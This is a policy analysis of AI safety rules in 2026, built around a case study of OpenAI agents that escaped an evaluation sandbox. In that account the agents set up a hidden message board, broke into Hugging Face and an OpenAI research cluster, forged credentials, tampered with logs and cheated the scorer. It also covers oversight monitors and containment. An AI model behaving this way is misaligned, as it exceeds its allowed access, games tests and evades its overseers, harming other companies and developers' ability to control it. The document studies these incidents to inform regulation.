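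Anthropic was still willing to pause some work without the pledge. It stopped its cyber tests in July, and it also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So far, whether a developer paused in 2026 seems to have depended more on whether something had just gone wrong than on what it had promised. This offers some reassurance about dangers that give a warning, but much less about one whose first incident is a catastrophe.

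SB 53 did little to hold Anthropic to its old pledge. A large developer can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic had also published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California can fine a company for breaking a promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, but the company decides which promises to include and how long to keep them.

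### Who could order a halt

Suppose an unreleased model gets out of its sandbox and the developer's managers decide to keep running it. If the company's SB 53 framework promised to stop in such a case, California's attorney general could sue for $1 million. The European Commission could ask questions if the company planned to sell the model in Europe, and the Commerce Department might find a reason to use export controls. A judge could perhaps issue an injunction under general law, as LASST is asking a Californian court to do. But none of the AI-specific rules gives an American or European official a clear power to order the company to switch the model off. These were the rules and commitments in force in December 2026:

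| Rule or commitment | Whom it binds | Internal use | Required before harm | Who can order a halt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Partly, if the model is meant for the EU market | Testing, risk reduction and security | The Commission can restrict availability in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
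| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Yes, through the framework and quarterly summaries | Published framework, risk assessment and transparency report | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| US order on voluntary testing | Nobody | Reported limits on staff access during review | Optional government access for up to 30 days | Nobody | None |
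| US export controls | Anyone transferring controlled technology abroad or to foreign nationals | Yes, for foreign staff | A licence, if the government requires one | Commerce Department | Fines, and prison for deliberate violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Yes, including training | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight | Nobody outside the company | None of its own, but possible claims over broken promises |
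| UK testing by AISI | Nobody | Only if the developer offers access | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | None |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies offering services to the public in China | No | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence opinion | Chinese regulators can suspend a service | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws |
| Company frameworks | The company that writes them | Partly, depending on the company | Tests, with stronger safeguards as abilities grow | The company's own leaders | None, unless the promise is in its SB 53 framework |

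## What the rules did when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and no official could have stopped them, because none knew about the danger in time. California officials later decided that the state's incident law didn't require a report. European officials heard from OpenAI before the public did, but couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. Of the year's break-ins, this one is the best test of current rules, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

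### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test that required them to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes whose only link to the outside was an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters it uses on released products. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and others running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

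The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Agents that were stuck, mostly on these tasks, reached the internet through the package service and set up a hidden message board where separate runs could share discoveries. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke into its servers to look. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program also checked how they had got them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

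Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Others refused, including some quoted by OpenAI that called the activity unethical and left. Another agent hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

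The intruders were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face noticed them through its monitoring, which uses AI to pick out serious alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later disclosed that some agents had also copied private test data into a public dataset. Nobody was hurt, and the main consequence was presumably the work of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials.

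Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this on 21 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out which company it could sue.

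OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both before the end of May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff treated this as an incident, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume. But the people leading the response didn't know what the message board meant, and the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July.

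### Was it a "critical safety incident" in California?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The enacted text in AGORA recognises four kinds of incident:

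1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

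OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but the first and third kinds require a death or injury, and there was none. The second kind is only slightly more likely to apply. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the harm it would cause, and the break-in fell far short of the law's thresholds. A lawyer could still argue that such a risk materialises as soon as a dangerous model escapes, even if little damage follows.

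State officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The fourth kind is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for evaluations as decisive because OpenAI was running this sort of test. That reading seems too broad. The law excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, whereas ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on the software in the test. If any evaluation counted, a developer could label most of its internal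 work as testing and never have to report a deception. The agents' first secret messages and first unauthorised internet access also happened in training, which is not an evaluation. And the reporting form that the law prescribes includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators evidently expected some reports of incidents inside the laboratory.

OpenAI would have a better argument that the agents hadn't used deceptive techniques against it, since exploiting a flaw is not obviously deception. But the agents also forged administrator credentials, and the METR and Redwood investigators found that they had tried to tamper with logs. Greenblatt describes the tampering as part of an effort to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats. Whether this meets the wording depends on whether a program that marks a test is part of the developer's "controls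 or monitoring", a description that fits logs better than scores.

The last requirement, that the deception demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, is probably the hardest to meet, because these agents broke in to get test answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and wrote that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. A company that had published that would find it awkward to maintain that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

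A careful lawyer could therefore defend either answer on the fourth kind, though the state's answer is somewhat safer. The findings on the logs also came out on 26 August, 16 days after Snow testified. In practice, the developer makes the first judgment, using evidence that nobody outside the company has seen, and a developer that reads the law narrowly is unlikely to be contradicted.

The narrow reading deprives the state of early warning. By 21 July, a report would have told officials almost nothing that wasn't already in the news. If the law had covered unauthorised internet access by an agent, and the 15 days had started with what the OpenAI team saw in late May, a report would have been due around the middle of June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The state couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop, but it could have asked whether anyone had closed the route to the internet.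 That question alone might have made the people who later led the response aware of the message board.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. His view is reasonable, because that bill required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its list of such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk had not demonstrably increased, but whether its agents had deceived it would not have mattered. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out, because incident reports are as confidential as the quarterly summaries.

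### Was it a "serious incident" in the European Union?

DLA Piper (2025) sets out the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
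- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is lower than California's. One death or serious property damage is enough, with no minimum sum for the damage. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition for leaving many of its terms vague or undefined.

The act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code of Practice adds deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement: two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

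OpenAI easily met any of these deadlines if they ran from 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the break-in. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites Commission officials as saying that both companies told them about their incidents before making them public. If the deadline ran from the first unauthorised internet access in May, OpenAI was late, but its agents hadn't yet caused any harm that the definition lists.

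Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The definition partly supports both conclusions. The agents got into another company's servers and took its credentials, which could count as serious harm to property. If the data identified people, the incident could also involve EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Neither argument is certain, because Hugging Face found no damage to its public services and the definition includes no measure of seriousness.

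If the agents hadn't attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have had to report anything. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. This was at least as alarming a sign that a developer can't contain its models as the break-in at another company. But only OpenAI's property was at risk, and a developer could fairly doubt that this counted as "serious harm". The EU's reporting duty, like most of California's, depends on who is harmed, so an escape that stays inside the company can go unreported even if it reveals a lot about the risk of another.

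Legal experts also dispute whether the act covers models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. OpenAI could contest this by arguing that the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement weakens that defence, but the next case may involve only an unreleased model.

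Even if courts accept the official's reading, the act would start to apply only when a model leaves the sandbox. The AI Office could then punish poor containment, but it would have no reason to examine the sandbox beforehand. Yet the act's most useful duties are to assess and reduce a model's risks, which a developer has to do before the model escapes.

### The Medicare portal and other late disclosures

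On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the site held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said no personal information was accessed. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the case public after a call with Sam Altman and complained that the company had taken too long.

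The harm was trivial, but the case matters because no AI law clearly entitled Australia to hear about it sooner. SB 53 didn't apply because nobody was hurt, and reports under it go confidentially to an office in California anyway. The EU's rules protect the EU market. KQED notes that California makes hacked companies disclose data breaches but has no comparable rule making AI developers disclose that their models escaped. A developer whose agent breaks into a company's systems therefore doesn't have to tell that company, even when the company has to tell the public.

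When KQED's article appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The article warned that other companies' silence didn't mean they had had no incidents. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Mission Local describes another case from May, in which agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. SB 53 covered none of these incidents either.

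The number of known cases is a poor guide to the total. Companies found some by searching their own records and admitted others when reporters called. Nobody forced OpenAI or Anthropic to search as widely as they did, and both published details that made them look bad. But a company that searches less carefully will report fewer incidents and, under present rules, look safer.

### What the authorities did

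The European Commission has gone furthest in using a law written for AI. In July its officials were willing to rely on what the companies told them and left open whether to follow up formally. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed at the Dublin summit that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. A panel of scientific experts, including Yoshua Bengio, is advising the office. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the EU's rules, and a dispute over whether the rules cover a model that escapes from testing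 could end up in court.

These requests have more legal force than anything that happened in Washington. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail". In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the break-in. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency is investigating the AI industry more widely. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer's events didn't prompt it, though the agency may well take them into account.

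California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation into the break-in. He can use general law as well as SB 53, so his office isn't bound by the view that OpenAI had nothing to report. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before knowing who was behind it. In Australia, the main public response was Albanese's complaint about the delay. Reports on all these inquiries describe questions, hearings and demands for documents, but no fines, criminal charges or orders to change how a company tests its models.

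That is not necessarily a failure, because four or five months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a complicated breach, and the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were new. But the inquiries began after the companies had decided which tests to stop and when to restart them.

The public also depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. (Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, which also excludes them.) The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, praised their report but pointed out that it hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. A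 regulator would most want to understand those failures, but the account of them comes from OpenAI.

### Were these only engineering failures?

Many critics of the companies don't accept that the models got out of control in any meaningful sense. In their view, a developer switched off its safeguards, told its models to hack, failed to watch them and should not have been surprised by the result. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes roughly this argument, stressing the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the warnings it missed. The other cases also fit this view. The tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into companies all involved the same contractor, Irregular, and at least Anthropic's and Meta's involved mistakes in setting up the test environment.

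OpenAI's own figures strongly support this reading. The company later tested how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They weren't running on these tests, but OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

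The hundredfold reduction is large, but the number of attacks that remain depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI's summary doesn't give. If agents had attacked the surrounding systems in 20% of runs, the rate would fall to 0.2%, and 100,000 runs would still produce about 200 attempts. The claim about the monitors is a judgment in hindsight. OpenAI had studied this incident and then improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on an escape that looks different.

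The engineering account also leaves out how the behaviour developed. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system and shared data with other agents without permission. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this probing, which may have taught the model to use similar tactics in the test. Switching off filters doesn't create such a tendency, though it stops the filters from catching it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was secure, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew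 about.

The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can lose control of its agents because of bad engineering, but they lead to different expectations. If the main problem was missing monitors, OpenAI's customers were never in much danger from this behaviour, and similar break-ins should become rare once developers monitor their tests properly. If it was what the model had learned, the model could also be dangerous in products whenever the other safeguards fail. The evidence partly supports both explanations, but the large effect of ordinary safeguards is a good reason not to use the break-in to predict what released models will do.

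Reading the break-ins as engineering failures weakens the case for new restrictions on selling models that already have working safeguards. But developers still need to test models with the safeguards off, and those tests will involve more dangerous models every year. The rules are already weakest at this stage. No AI law in force clearly obliges a contractor like Irregular to check that its test environments are closed, even though one contractor's mistake can give several developers' models internet access at once.

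The engineering reading also makes a rule for testing easier to justify. If a monitor and a person with the authority to stop the run would have prevented most of the damage, a legal duty to have both is workable and probably cheap compared with a serious break-in. A duty to contain capable agents might achieve very little if nobody knew how to stop them from escaping. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law requiring this would add little at OpenAI while the company keeps its own rule. It would matter more at a developer that hasn't yet had an incident like the one involving Hugging Face, or that decides during a close race that the monitors cost too much.

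## Whether the proposed restraints would reduce the risk

A legal duty to monitor models during training and testing would probably have done more to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face than any other rule proposed since. Powers to shut a model down or block its release would have made little difference, because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test and nobody with the authority to stop them knew about the attack. Such powers would matter more if a company knew about a danger and carried on anyway. None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026, and President Trump opposes binding rules.

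### Monitoring during training and testing

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the amendments would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. Developers would also need stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls. SB 53 lets developers choose their own precautions for internal use, whereas the amendments would set a minimum.

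The best evidence for a rule requiring monitoring is OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But an alarm helps only if someone understands it and acts on it, and OpenAI's staff failed to do that with the warnings of May and early July. A useful law would therefore have to require a prompt response as well as monitoring.

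OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party. It might also exclude the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, if the statistics there weren't confidential. California could fix this by covering any unauthorised access, including access to the developer's own systems.

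The cost of stronger safeguards is uncertain. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its own had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. Suppose monitoring costs the industry $500 million a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion attack. If that chance was 2% a year, monitoring would prevent $1 billion of expected damage a year, which justifies the cost, but if it was 0.5%, monitoring would prevent only $250 million, which doesn't. People who agree about how well monitoring works can therefore disagree about the law because they estimate the chance of an attack differently.

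OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Any change that missed the deadline would need a new bill.

### Emergency powers to stop a model

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials order a halt, a power that current AI laws do not give them. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. It covers companies that offer an AI system as an online service, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it.

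Several kinds of incident are covered even if they cause no harm, such as when a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend. If a model's unintended conduct does cause harm, the threshold is ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which is far lower than California's.

The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after deciding that an incident has occurred. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine would take about 15% of its revenue for as long as it refused. That is a much stronger incentive to comply than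 SB 53's fine of $1 million per violation.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in at all. But the exclusion may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not, though it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The agents also first gained unauthorised internet access during training rather than testing, so OpenAI might have had to report that in June. However, the bill defines the companies it covers by the technology they offer to others, and it is unclear whether their duties extend to a model they never offer.

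An emergency order couldn't have stopped the July attack, because neither the government nor OpenAI's security team knew about it until it was over. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports a related objection from Bill Gates, who prefers mandatory monitoring because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He is right that OpenAI could switch off its agents, but his objection is weaker against the emergency power, which is meant for a company that can stop its model but won't.

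Another bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would regulate more of what happens inside AI laboratories. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, points out that loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report an agent's escape from its sandbox without first working out whether the agent had deceived anyone.

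The FRONTIER Act would therefore have given officials a better chance of hearing about the danger before July. They still might not have been able to order a halt, because a few hidden messages and an unexpected internet connection hardly amount to an imminent catastrophe. The Act would let officials ask questions early but require strong evidence before they gave orders. That may be sensible, because an unnecessary shutdown could do serious harm if hospitals or banks rely on the model. The Kill Switch Act addresses that problem by requiring the government to consider milder steps, such as disabling one ability or switching users to an earlier version.

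Neither bill had passed by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Lieu plans to reintroduce his. In September the Senate blocked a simpler bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required developers to include a way to shut their systems down.

### A duty of care

Negligence law usually applies after harm has occurred. In September a group of senators discussed a federal duty of care that would apply earlier. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could try to block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the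 Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

The power to demand proof would be the most useful part, because an official wouldn't have to wait for a victim to sue before asking a developer why it had skipped a worthwhile safeguard. But the negotiators hadn't settled what "reasonable" meant. A power to block releases also wouldn't have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the aim as dealing with biological or nuclear threats, and a law limited to those would have covered none of the year's break-ins.

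The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. If the federal duty proved vague and the states lost their reporting rules, the public could have less protection than before.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Other proposals would strengthen liability instead. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let victims sue a developer whose AI causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it (*Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, National Law Review). That would help with the problem of intent when an agent breaks in without being asked, but it would still depend on victims knowing whom to sue and wanting to sue.

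### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". This would give evaluators information they otherwise lack, because someone working at the company can read the logs of a training run and ask the staff about them. An outsider who visits before a release sees a finished model and whatever documents the company provides.

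An outside evaluator at OpenAI in May might have seen the first hidden message and asked whether agents could still communicate. That would have helped only if the evaluator had been looking at that run and someone had been required to answer the question. OpenAI's own staff had the same access and missed the connection. An outsider has less reason to assume everything is under control, but is no better able to read millions of transcripts.

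To be useful, embedded evaluators would need to choose what to examine, publish their findings without the company's approval, and warn a public authority if managers ignored them. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood could examine after the break-in. The September promises are voluntary, and a company can end or narrow the access when the findings become embarrassing. Congress could make the access compulsory, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists continuous independent evaluation among the leading ideas there.

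### Slowing down together

Amodei also wants companies to coordinate the pace of development. In September, three state legislators who wrote their states' frontier AI laws made a more specific request. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework and let third parties verify it. They presented it as a stopgap rather than a replacement for legislation, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

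Slower development gives oversight more time to improve. In the earlier worked example, the failure rate had to halve every three months to keep expected damage constant. If the same growth in use and damage took two years instead of one, the failure rate would need to halve only every six months. The extra time helps only if developers use it to improve their safeguards. If OpenAI had run the July test six months later with the same sandbox and the monitors still off, its agents might well have escaped anyway.

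A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and a joint slowdown is meant to solve that problem. According to The Next Web, 1,134 people working in AI asked the US government in July for a way to slow the race. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee, thought government action was still needed after OpenAI's pause, because only the leading companies can risk slowing down.

Competition law may also be an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products risk being accused of running a cartel, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from dangerous work. An AI agreement might fare better if it set safety standards rather than release dates, but firm limits on pace would probably need an exemption from Congress.

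A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to access secured systems without authorisation. Models in 2026 can arguably do both, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model has to meet.

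No pacing agreement bound the laboratories in early December. Pacing would have the greatest effect of all the proposals if everyone complied, but it would also require giving up the most and be the hardest to enforce.

### Agreement between countries

National rules leave gaps when AI companies operate across borders, as the Australian government found when it waited twelve weeks to hear from OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that doesn't depend on the United States or China acting first. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, would open their combined markets only to AI companies that met shared safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system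 for reporting incidents.

With the reporting system, Australia could have learned of the Medicare intrusion sooner. The market condition would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, because a country can't refuse entry to a model that its developer never intends to sell. A country could make entry depend on how the developer tests all its models, including unreleased ones, but it would then have to inspect laboratories in California.

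Companies can also withdraw from a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union because it considered the regulations unpredictable. Abandoning a large group of countries would cost a company more than abandoning one, especially if the group's requirements resembled what companies already do elsewhere. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed greater coordination and an international AI agency, and LaForge and Orr hope that countries will agree on a joint programme for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. That programme would only be an agenda, and countries would still have to negotiate the tests and penalties.

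### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so Democrats would need four Republican senators if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

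Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. In September he had said that existing powers were adequate to deal with technology companies. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that he has since declared himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. In early December, AP found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

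Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, thinks a strong standalone bill is unlikely to survive a veto unless another shocking incident changes opinion. He suggests attaching smaller measures to bills the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. These measures could include more money for the federal body most likely to supervise AI. Measures with wide support in both parties, perhaps including incident reporting, might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Cruz said in November that he hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

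Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Members of Congress got little from OpenAI when they asked for its records in 2026, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. They could use these to demand evidence on matters that METR and Redwood didn't examine, including what OpenAI's managers knew in May. According to National Law Review, House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, though the request isn't currently binding.

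### Do rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission suspects large laboratories of seeking rules that keep out smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that this could happen because every developer would need safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which OpenAI can afford more easily than a new company can. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when trying to limit state requirements. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

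This objection is a good reason to change who has to comply. Both SB 53 and the Kill Switch Act use a revenue threshold of $500 million, which exempts most start-ups. But a company with little revenue and a lot of funding from investors can still train a dangerous model. It might be better to base the requirement on the activity. Anyone running a highly capable agent on hacking tasks with its safeguards off would need a monitor and someone ready to stop the agent, while a small company that never runs such tests would pay nothing.

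The objection is stronger against a federal law that replaces state rules with vague duties. Large companies would no longer have to follow rules from 50 state legislatures, and their own lawyers could help define the federal standard. The objection would also apply strongly to a licensing system in which existing companies advise on who gets a licence.

### Do the proposals fix the engineering?

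The newsletter AI Central argues that the Senate's duty of care, company audits and embedded evaluators mostly concern organisation and market access, and that they miss the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits called the break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

That criticism refutes the claim that controlling releases would have prevented the break-in. It is less convincing against audits, since an auditor can examine a sandbox and ask to see the monitor working. An audit that only checked whether the company had the right committees would miss the problem, so the law would have to require auditors to test containment. OpenAI's proposed amendments address the engineering directly, although AI Central's list of remedies omits them.

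### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no official can switch off every copy. Emergency shutdown therefore won't work for open-weight models, and neither will any rule that relies on the developer to monitor its users. The Kill Switch Act may not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it applies to those offering a model through an online service or something similar. Lieu responds in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the models already making unauthorised attacks are advanced closed ones.

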